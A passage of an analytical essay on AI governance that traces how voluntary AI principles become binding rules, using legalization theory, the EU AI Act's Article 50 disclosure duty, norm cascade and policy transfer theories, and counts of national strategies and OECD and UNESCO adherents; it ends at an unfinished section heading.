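# How voluntary AI principles become binding rules, or fail to

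## What makes an AI principle voluntary or binding?

AI principles are published statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Typical principles are that a system should treat people fairly, that someone should answer for its mistakes, and that the people it affects should be able to learn how it reached a decision. Governments, companies, professional bodies and international organisations have issued hundreds of these documents since about 2016. By June 2020, an inventory kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch listed over 150 frameworks and guidelines, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*. Almost none had legal force when they appeared, so a company that ignored one broke no law by doing so. Some of the same ideas are now in statutes and a treaty, but many others remain voluntary.

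A few institutions recur in this history. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies that studies policy and agrees on shared recommendations. The G7 is a forum for the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it cannot make law. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that drafts treaties. The European Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them.

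### Principles, pledges, codes and standards

A voluntary principle is a statement of how people should build or use AI that no court or regulator can enforce as such, whoever issues it. Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024, but the principles are still voluntary. A pledge is narrower, because named companies promise to do specific things, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release. A code turns general aims into a list of measures that an organisation can adopt, as the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI does. Technical standards are usually even more detailed. Engineers and managers follow them, and auditors can check the result. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

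Lawyers group all of these under the term soft law. The law professor Gary Marchant, whom Brookings quotes, defines it as frameworks that "set forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government". Some writers extend the term beyond written expectations without legal force. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, includes insurers' requirements for coverage and the working procedures of laboratories. That breadth suits the paper's aim of finding every available means of steering AI before a treaty exists, but it is less helpful for tracing how principles become law, since an insurer's conditions are contract terms that a court may well enforce.

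A binding rule is one that a court, regulator or treaty makes obligatory. Such a rule can still be widely ignored, while almost everyone can comply with a voluntary standard because customers insist on it or because products that depart from it do not work with other companies' products.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Voluntary and binding principles do differ, but there is also considerable variation within each category. Scholars of international relations faced this problem with treaties long before AI principles existed. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes an arrangement's legal character along three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a commitment legally binds the parties, so that a breach has legal consequences. Precision is the extent to which the text unambiguously defines what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation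 is the extent to which third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the other two. The examples below use the scoring from Abbott and colleagues, who simplified each dimension to high or low.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
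|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975); technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

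The Vienna Convention was binding but vague. States that joined it took on treaty obligations, but most of the substantive commitments were worded generally or only encouraged action, and no independent body had authority to apply them. The Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was voluntary but fairly precise. Its signatories showed that they didn't intend it to be legally binding by specifying that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty. Technical standards are similar, because a standard can define a measurement exactly without obliging anyone to use it.

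A vague law can still be strong if courts interpret it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to decide case by case what that covers. Vagueness weakens a rule most when delegation is also low, because the party that the rule should restrain then gets to interpret it. The word "fair" therefore constrains a company more in a statute that judges apply than in the company's own charter, even if the surrounding sentences are the same.

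A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "drive slowly" to mean 40. A speed limit of 55 would be more precise but wouldn't slow them down. Drafters can also soften a binding text by qualifying its obligations. Under the UN climate convention, parties must limit emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances.

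The scheme deliberately leaves out content and compliance. Content is excluded since a declaration without legal force can have the same substance as a treaty or a statute. If the definition of law included compliance, it would be impossible to ask whether law increases compliance. Both omissions are useful for studying AI principles, because the same few ideas recur in documents with very different legal force.

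Arrangements can become more legalized over time, though not always along the same dimension. The ozone regime began with legal obligations and added precision two years later. Human rights began with the non-binding Universal Declaration of 1948, and a later covenant imposed legal duties and set up modest institutions to oversee them. But Abbott and colleagues found no general rule that arrangements become more legalized. The rules on whaling stayed at about the same level of legalization while their content changed, and international monetary arrangements became less legalized when countries moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

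### Routes to legal force

A principle becomes binding when someone with authority attaches a legal consequence to it. The most direct route is a statute. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations when the EU chose binding rules in the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A treaty can also make principles binding, but only on the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Pasqua describes in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* how a committee had first consulted widely and drawn up possible elements of a legal framework.

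The executive branch can often act without a new statute. A president or prime minister can direct government departments by order, and an agency can make rules under powers that the legislature has already given it. These actions may be only loosely connected to the voluntary text. Brookings cites the wireless standard behind Wi-Fi 6, which the engineers' association IEEE developed. In April 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission opened a large band of radio spectrum so that devices could take full advantage of the standard. The order made the standard more useful but did not require manufacturers to follow it.

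A code can also become a recognised way to prove compliance with an existing law. The AI Act allows this for its duties to mark and label AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that signing the code is optional but affects how regulators treat a firm. Once the Commission has assessed a code as adequate, regulators will concentrate on whether signatories follow it. Firms that don't sign have to show that their own methods meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code measure by measure, and they can expect more requests for information. Regulators may also count adherence to the code in a firm's favour when they set a fine.

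Principles can also become binding without an AI law, in two ways. A government can write a principle into its purchasing conditions, which bind only the suppliers that accept the contract. A regulator or court can also act against a company that breaks a public promise, even one it made voluntarily, on the ground that the promise misled people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has this power over deceptive claims to consumers.

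### From a guideline to Article 50

The principle that people should know when they are dealing with a machine has moved most of the way from voluntary to binding on these dimensions. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The AI Act's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, now summarises the group's seven principles. One of them is transparency, which includes "making humans aware that they communicate or interact with an AI system".

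At that stage the idea scored low on all three dimensions. No company had to follow it, the group had not settled exactly when a notice was required or when none was needed, and no authority was responsible for deciding. Some of the group's members thought this insufficient. In a joint statement, *AI ethic guidance a first step* (BEUC, 2019), the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC and the digital-rights group Access Now supported the guidelines but called for safeguards backed by enforcement.

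Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI system. Providers are those who develop an AI system, or have it developed, and then market it or put it into service under their own name. The information must be clear and must be given by the first interaction. The requirement does not apply where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that the system is AI. It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless members of the public use them to report an offence.

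The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A law that the EU adopted earlier that summer delayed other parts of the Act, but AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, points out that the delay for marking synthetic content does not extend to this duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

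Delegation is also high. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, together with the Commission's AI Office for systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to these authorities, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over the interpretation of Article 50.

Article 50(1) is not precise about what a proper notice looks like, so much of the practical detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. The guidelines exclude spam filters and ordinary out-of-office emails. A single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but AI companions and systems that talk to children will probably need to repeat it. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the system an "assistant"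 is enough. The Commission also expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating for someone, to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, although Article 50(1) mentions only disclosing that the system is an AI.

These guidelines are themselves non-binding. A provider therefore has a legal duty stated in fairly general terms, and detailed guidance on how to meet it that a court could reject. The statute created demand for more soft law on this subject, and a provider that breaches the duty risks a fine.

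### Resemblance and influence

Pasqua writes that the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights "can be traced back" to the 2019 guidelines. That may well be right, but the order of events and the similarity between the two texts don't establish it. Both texts may have drawn on a third, or drafters facing the same problem may have arrived at the same remedy independently. In 2018, before the expert group published anything, California passed a law against using undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying goods or to sway their votes.

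The difficulty grows with scale. Pasqua also reports that an OECD database lists more than 900 national policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, aligned with the OECD principles. "Aligned" covers both policies that a government took from the OECD and those it would have written anyway. He describes China's rules as broadly consistent with some international principles but primarily reflecting national priorities, a case that a count of similar texts would misclassify.

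Four checks together make a better attribution test. The first is whether the two texts share distinctive wording. An unusual definition or exception that appears in both is good evidence of copying, but a word like "transparency" is very little evidence because nearly everyone uses it. Article 50 and the expert group both refer to people interacting with an AI system, which is also weak evidence because it is hard to think of another natural way to say it.

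The second check is whether the lawmakers cited their source, and here the evidence is better. Recital 27 of the Act, in the Council of the EU's text, cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats the disclosure idea. But recitals explain a law and do not create duties of their own, and this one presents the principles as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. It does not state that Article 50 came from them.

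The third check is whether the same people drafted both passages. The Commission appointed the expert group and later proposed the Act, which connects the two, but less closely than evidence that the same officials worked on both passages would.

The last step is to look for a more likely source, and EU consumer protection law is one for part of Article 50(1). The article's exception for obvious cases draws on that law's "average consumer", as the European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines. The expert group is still a credible source for the general duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

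## What do the theories of norm cascades and policy transfer predict?

The attribution test can show where one rule came from, but it cannot explain why dozens of governments adopt similar rules within a few years of each other, or why principles that nearly everyone has endorsed sometimes go no further. Two bodies of political science theory address these questions. Norm theory concerns shared standards of appropriate behaviour and how they spread among states, while policy transfer theory concerns how governments borrow from each other. Both took shape in the 1990s, long before the current AI principles, so neither was designed to fit the AI record.

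### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different people are active at each stage, with different motives and methods.

Norms emerge because particular people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, want to change what counts as acceptable. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention on the treatment of the wounded and of medical staff. The theory attributes such people's efforts to empathy, altruism and belief in the idea, because self-interest doesn't explain them well. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuading others, and their choice of words matters a lot. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress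 until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women, which linked it to well-established human rights norms.

Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some set one up to promote their norm, as Dunant did. Others use an existing organisation with other purposes, which affect what they can promote. At the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about meeting basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. The OECD is one such existing organisation for AI principles.

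The cascade begins at a tipping point, when enough states have adopted the norm to change what others expect of a normal state. Campaigners at home then matter less. States that have already adopted the norm, international organisations and activist networks press the rest to follow. They praise and criticise governments, monitor what they do, and sometimes add sanctions or aid. Governments give in partly because they want other states to regard them as legitimate, which also helps them with their own citizens. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to be well thought of. Governments unsure of their international standing should therefore be the keenest adopters. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less secure about its political leadership role.

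At the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and no longer debate it. Few people now discuss whether women should vote, for example. Professional training is a major cause of internalisation, because it teaches doctors, lawyers and economists what to value, and governments then hire them. Internalised norms are powerful but hard to study because people rarely argue about them.

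Most norms enter international rules or organisations before they cascade, and written rules help by settling what counts as a violation. But norms can cascade without this step. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had a regional commission on women from 1928, as in places with no such body.

Norm cascade theory is about acceptance, which is different from legal force. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, a norm could cascade through every government while obligation and delegation stayed low. Finnemore and Sikkink also separate the existence of a norm from compliance with it, and they look for evidence that a norm exists in how governments justify their actions. The United States kept landmines in South Korea but felt it had to explain why, which they take as a sign that it recognised an emerging norm against the mines.

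### The evidence from suffrage and landmines

The best evidence for a tipping point comes from the spread of women's suffrage, for which Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a quantitative study by Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930. Some forty-eight more did so in the following twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so even where they faced no domestic pressure.

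The change in causes is better evidence of a norm cascade than the change in speed. Governments that ignore one another can still adopt similar policies at about the same time if something affects them all at once, as the release of ChatGPT did in late 2022. The spread of women's suffrage after 1930 is harder to explain that way, because some governments granted women the vote without a strong domestic movement demanding it.

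The campaign against anti-personnel landmines moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa treaty that December. The treaty only opened for signature that month, so the figure must refer to signatures, which did not yet bind those states to the full treaty.

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when they would. One of their two tentative hypotheses is that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In their two cases, the threshold was twenty states in 1930 and sixty in 1997, each about a third of the total at the time. But two cases are not many, and scholars identified both thresholds after the event.

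The other hypothesis is that it matters which states join. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty banning them mattered more than the support of a country that had never made or used any. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The landmine ban cascaded even though the United States refused to sign, so not every critical state has to join. The most powerful states don't have to go first either. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States.

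The content of a norm may matter too. Some of the scholars whom Finnemore and Sikkink review argue that clear, specific norms are more effective than complex or ambiguous ones. Keck and Sikkink argue that norms spread best across cultures if they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to effect is short, or if they demand legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, never reached a tipping point. Richard Price disagrees, arguing that history matters more than any intrinsic quality. His evidence is that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet are the only ones to have attracted such a prohibition. If Keck and Sikkink are right, a ban on AI weapons that attack civilians should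 spread more easily than a duty to document training data.

### How governments borrow policies

Norm theory explains little about the text that a government ends up with, which is the focus of policy transfer research. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, describe transfer as using knowledge about policies, institutions, administrative arrangements and ideas from one political setting to develop them in another. The source can be a foreign country or the government's own past.

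Benson and Jordan recount in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* that Dolowitz and Marsh originally named six kinds of people and bodies that transfer policies: elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, policy experts and entrepreneurs, and supranational institutions. They may transfer something as concrete as an agency or a legal instrument, or as loose as a goal, an ideology or an attitude. They can also transfer a negative lesson, when officials study a foreign policy and decide to avoid it. The line between voluntary and coerced transfers is blurry. EU member states, for instance, must carry out EU policies, but their own ministers approve those policies first.

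Transfers also differ in degree. In copying, a government takes over a policy more or less whole. In emulation, it keeps the idea behind the policy but designs its own version. It can also combine elements from several countries, which Dolowitz and Marsh call hybridisation or synthesis. In inspiration, the loosest degree, a foreign example prompts a government to act, but the result may look nothing like the original. Benson and Jordan report few clear cases of copying outside Europe. Ideas and norms seem to cross borders more easily than institutions and programmes, because domestic institutions obstruct them less. Given that finding, we would expect AI principles to spread much further than AI statutes.

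*Understanding the transfer of policy failure* (Stone, 2017) sets out Dolowitz and Marsh's three reasons why a borrowed policy may fail. A transfer is uninformed if the borrower knows too little about how or why the policy works in its original setting. It is incomplete if the borrower leaves out a feature on which the original's success depended. It is inappropriate if political, cultural or economic conditions in the two places are too different. Stone's example is the privatisation that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed on poorer countries in the late twentieth century. Privatisation depends heavily on strong property rights and a developed legal system, which many of those countries lacked and had no time to build, so it often led to corruption. Stone notes that critics most often describe these transfers as both incomplete and inappropriate. A country that copied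 the EU's AI Act without bodies able to inspect AI systems would run a similar risk.

### Four reasons why policies spread

Diffusion researchers study the same process by looking for patterns across many countries rather than following one borrowed law. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, define policy diffusion as occurring when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decisions. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides independently, in response to its own circumstances. Before asking which of four mechanisms was responsible, researchers have to show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict which governments adopt a policy and when.

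**Coercion** occurs when a powerful state or organisation changes a weaker one's incentives, for example by attaching conditions to a loan. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure and show that they wanted this particular policy and that the countries that adopted it were the ones that depended on them.

**Competition** gives a country a reason to match a rival's rules if they attract investment or help the rival's exporters, even if the country would have preferred to keep its old rules. This theory therefore predicts that countries will follow their closest economic competitors more than the world's largest powers. Simmons and colleagues criticise studies that treat a country's general openness to trade as proof of competition, since openness creates little pressure if none of the country's competitors has changed policy.

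**Learning** occurs when a policy's results elsewhere change what officials believe about it. In the idealised version, officials start with a range of estimates of how well the policy works, and each new result shifts their best guess and narrows the range. They can still reach the wrong answer, and they tend to rely on whichever examples come easily to mind, such as a neighbour or a famous success. If governments are learning, a policy should spread more after measurable success than after failure. AI laws are so recent that governments have had few results to learn from.

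**Emulation** is copying a policy to gain standing, whether or not the policy works. The expected rewards include legitimacy and a better chance of survival, according to E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations*. Emulation is the mechanism closest to a norm cascade, because the wish to belong drives both.

Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons drew together a set of studies on the spread of markets and democracy and found strong support for competition and emulation. They found less support for fully rational learning, which requires more information and better reasoning than governments can manage in practice. Aydin observes in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* that it is often difficult to tell whether a particular imported policy reflects outside pressure, unthinking imitation or real learning.

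### The Brussels effect

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In the de facto form, companies that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe choose to follow them everywhere, without other governments having to act. In the de jure form, foreign governments pass similar laws. Companies that already comply may lobby for these laws so that their local rivals have to comply too. EU rules are also easy to copy because they are detailed and available in many languages, and the EU offers technical help.

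Bradford gives five conditions for a jurisdiction to have this kind of influence:

- It has a large consumer market that companies cannot afford to leave.
- It has institutions capable of regulating that market.
- It has the political will to set strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
- Companies would rather have one product or practice worldwide than several.

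The last condition best explains why the effect appears in some fields and not others. A merger between global companies cannot go ahead in one country and not in another, so the strictest authority's decision applies everywhere. A chatbot that can limit its notice to users in Europe would not meet the condition.

Theories of competition between governments often predict a race to the bottom, in which countries relax their rules to attract business, while Bradford predicts that companies will follow a country's strict rules abroad as well. Both predictions can hold if they concern different kinds of rules. A government that regulates sales to its consumers has little reason to fear that the consumers will leave, but one that regulates companies based on where their laboratories are may well worry that the companies will move.

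Bradford distinguishes the Brussels effect from coercion because the EU doesn't have to force anyone. Simmons and colleagues view coercion more broadly, and include softer forms in which a large country's own decision leaves smaller ones with little choice but to follow. Some examples of the Brussels effect would probably qualify.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics often call the life cycle too linear because its three stages suggest steady progress. Finnemore and Sikkink do not predict that every norm will succeed. They state that completing the cycle is "not an inevitable process" and that many norms never reach a tipping point. But they say much less about norms that succeed and then decline. In 2025 five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa landmine treaty, so one of the theory's two main examples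 has partly reversed. Defenders of the theory could reply, perhaps correctly, that these countries had never internalised the ban. But if any reversal proves that a norm was not internalised, the claim that internalised norms are stable becomes true by definition.

Another objection is that norms change as they spread. Krook and True (2012), in *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms*, criticise the standard models for treating a norm's content as fixed while its adoption spreads. They followed two gender-equality norms at the United Nations, one calling for gender balance among decision-makers and the other for gender mainstreaming (considering the effects on women and men in every area of policy). The two came together briefly in the mid-1990s, then developed largely separately and often in tension. Stone makes a similar point about policies, which local officials reinterpret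 and combine with other models until the result may work quite differently from the original. She prefers the term "translation", and thinks that simply dividing cases into successes and failures overlooks what governments learn by trial and error.

The scale from copying to inspiration already allows for much of this adaptation, which may be what makes a borrowed policy work. But adaptation also makes the theories harder to test. If a very different local version still counts as adoption, almost any law on the same subject would confirm them. For example, a count of countries that endorse "transparency" could show a cascade in the use of the word even if each country meant something different by it.

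Adopting a norm may also change little in practice. A government that signs up for its reputation gets much of the benefit on the day it signs, and may do nothing afterwards. This does not refute Finnemore and Sikkink, who separate a norm's existence from behaviour and add that activists can use the gap to embarrass leaders into changing course. But it does mean that we can't judge whether a norm works by counting its adopters. Policies can also spread without working. Stone cites research by Park and Berry on performance-related pay for civil servants, which the United States introduced in 1978. Evaluations found it largely unsuccessful in the federal government, yet governments in Europe, Australia and the United States continued to adopt it.

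The most serious criticism of policy transfer is that it may not be a distinct process. Oliver James and Martin Lodge argued in 2003 that it is very hard to separate from ordinary policymaking, in which officials routinely consider what others have done. It is also hard to tell from independent invention. Benson and Jordan describe some of James and Lodge's objections as unanswered and warn that researchers could stretch the concept to cover nearly any movement of knowledge. They still consider it useful if researchers consolidate it as well as extend it. A more practical reply is to treat independent invention as the default explanation, as Simmons and colleagues do for groups of countries, and to require evidence of borrowing. The attribution test does the same for individual laws.

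### Six predictions

The first four predictions below come from norm theory and the other two from research on policy transfer. They can be tested only if some of their terms are defined beforehand. Adoption can mean endorsing a declaration or passing a binding rule, and counting the two together could make a cascade of statements look like a cascade of law. A norm should count as settled if nearly all the relevant states have accepted it, even if some people still argue about it. Whether a borrowed rule fits a country has to be judged by the country's institutions when it adopted the rule, not by how well the rule later worked. Textual traces are a test only of copying and close emulation, because a law that was merely inspired by another may share no wording with it.

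| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Adoption speeds up after about a third of states, including critical ones, have joined. | Adoption slows or stays at the same pace after that point, or takes off long before it. |
| 2. Late adopters act without domestic pressure. | Late adopters act mainly where local campaigners, companies or scandals create demand for a rule. |
| 3. Clear norms against bodily harm spread furthest. | Vague or procedural norms spread as far or further, while clear norms against physical harm stall. |
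| 4. Settled norms stop being disputed. | Governments that accepted a norm reopen the argument, or postpone or repeal the rules based on it. |
| 5. Borrowing leaves traces in the text. | Drafters say that they followed a foreign model closely, but the two texts share no distinctive definitions, structure or exceptions. |
| 6. Poorly fitted transfers fail. | Borrowed rules work where the necessary institutions are missing, or fail just as often where they are present. |

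## Did AI principles spread as a norm cascade?

In a norm cascade, states accept a norm partly because other states already have. The spread of AI principles resembles one in its timing, since companies, governments and other organisations published most of the early principles between 2017 and 2019. To tell whether it was a cascade, we need to know how many governments have committed themselves, when they did so, and whether they all committed to the same thing.

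### Counting the documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, French, German, Greek or Italian, which probably explains why the list contains nothing from a Chinese issuer. American and British organisations produced 34 of the 84. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Private companies issued 19 documents and government agencies 18, so most of the documents were not adopted by states.

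Later surveys produced very different totals because they counted different things. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents in 2020, and Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 in 2023. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019. They included every kind of soft law, such as private standards and best practices. About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, and only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

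These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The most recent count is from January 2024, when AlgorithmWatch's inventory listed 173 guidelines, according to *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025). The inventory already had over 150 in June 2020, so it grew by less than 16% in three and a half years. AlgorithmWatch may have been searching less thoroughly by then, but rule-makers also seem to have moved on to standards and legal rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations.

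### Shared words, different meanings

Jobin and colleagues sorted the content of their 84 documents by hand into eleven themes. Palladino, in *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, did something similar with 61 documents, leaving out those on a single issue such as privacy. The table compares the themes that appear in both studies.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues | Palladino |
|---|---|---|
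| Transparency | 87% | 89% |
| Fairness | 81% | 64% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 66% |
| Privacy | 56% | 75% |
| Autonomy | 40% | 28% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 25% |
| Dignity | 15% | 34% |

Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Avoiding harm, which Palladino divides into narrower headings such as safety and security, appeared in 71%.

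The ranking depends on the sample. Privacy comes fifth in one study and second in the other. In an early version of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), it tied for first with fairness, ahead of transparency. How finely a researcher divides the themes also matters. The earlier reviews tabulated in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reduced their material to between three and ten shared principles. Still, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy recur in nearly every review.

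Agreement is weaker on what these words require. Palladino separates principles from the specific requirements that would satisfy them. Transparency is a principle in 89% of the documents, while explainability is a requirement in 82%, documentation in 57%, notification in 38%, and access to data and code in only 13%. Two organisations can therefore both endorse transparency without sharing any practical measure.

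Jobin and colleagues found similar differences. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits to improve transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some documents described fairness as the absence of bias, and others as a right to challenge a decision and obtain redress. The documents also differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should be responsible when something went wrong. Some recommendations conflict. Collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

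The popularity of transparency also counts against prediction 3, that clear norms against bodily harm spread furthest. Transparency is procedural and vague, yet it appears in more documents than avoiding harm does. In the documents that mention harm, the term often covers discrimination or loss of privacy as well as physical injury.

### What governments write in their AI strategies

National AI strategies are better evidence about states, because each one sets out a government's own plans. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories. They found that by the end of 2025, 95 countries had a strategy that was strictly about AI and covered the whole country. They excluded strategies that they could not obtain or that were not in English, and counted updated versions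 as separate documents. They then compared the resulting 74 national strategies with one another and with three regional ones.

The researchers first read the strategies for recurring ideas and sorted these into goals, approaches and principles. They then reread each strategy and copied out the passages that matched one of these ideas. They recorded each idea only as present or absent, so a single sentence on ethics counts as much as a whole chapter.

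Ethical use of AI appeared in 68 of the 74 strategies, almost as many as the 71 that supported national AI research. More demanding commitments were much rarer. Only 23 strategies had human rights among their goals, fewer than 35 mentioned respect for human dignity, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. Explainability and reliability became noticeably more common after 2020. Faveri and Bhasin report no comparable fall in how often any principle appeared, but dignity and inclusion never became widespread.

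The trends over time are less reliable than the totals. Faveri and Bhasin added up raw numbers for each year, and 18 of the strategies date from 2019 but only three from 2017. An idea can seem to rise or fall just because governments published more or fewer strategies that year. Faveri and Bhasin point out that percentages would not have solved the problem, because in a year with three strategies, one document changes the result by 33 percentage points.

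The study does not establish why the strategies are alike. Becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59 of them, which suggests that governments were competing. Nearly all mention ethics, which looks more like emulation, since mentioning it is easy and a strategy without it would seem incomplete. African strategies resemble the African Union's strategy especially closely, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity of their own used it as a template. But the African Union's strategy dates from 2024, so it cannot explain any similarity with older national strategies.

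### The one-third threshold

According to prediction 1, adoption should speed up once about a third of states have joined. The UN has 193 members, so the 65th state to join would pass that threshold.

The OECD counts 47 adherents to its AI principles, equal to about 24% of the UN's 193 member states. The total may be 48, since Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reports ten adherents outside the OECD, which has 38 members. The principles are therefore 17 or 18 states short of a third. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. But only eight G20 countries were outside the OECD, so adding all eight would bring the total to at most 56, or 29%.

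About four-fifths of the adherents are OECD members, and no more than ten other governments have joined in seven years. A norm cascade should have brought in non-members at a growing rate.

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, unanimously approved a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, according to UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Because they all adopted it at once, there were no early adopters for others to follow, so the vote is not evidence for or against the prediction. UNESCO's membership also differs slightly from the UN's, and in 2021 it did not include the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies.

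### What UNESCO's members agreed to

The Recommendation is voluntary, and states may apply it through legislation or any other measures they consider appropriate. It sets out values and principles and covers eleven policy areas, including data, health, education and the environment. Some provisions are quite specific, such as the one stating that governments and others should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments with extensive surveillance programmes approved that provision along with everyone else. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit recommendations to their national authorities and report on what they have done, but a government that does neither faces no penalty.

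UNESCO's main tool for following up is the readiness assessment, which examines how well a country's laws, institutions and skills equip it to carry out the Recommendation. UNESCO launched the method in December 2022, after member states asked for help working out where they stood. It launched a companion tool for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems at the same time. India's assessment examined governance, workforce readiness and infrastructure, and drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). UNESCO produced it with India's IT ministry, which gives the assessors access but makes the result closer to advice than to an inspection. A readiness assessment could still prevent some of the failures that policy transfer theory predicts, by showing a government which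 institutions it lacks before it borrows a foreign law.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but has since announced that it will withdraw again, effective 31 December 2026. *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, places this among a series of American withdrawals, including those ordered by a January 2026 memorandum, which told the government to leave 66 international organisations. The stated reason, that those organisations no longer served American interests, is an objection to the organisations and not necessarily to the idea that AI should be fair or transparent. The United States also still belongs to the OECD.

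### When joining costs nothing

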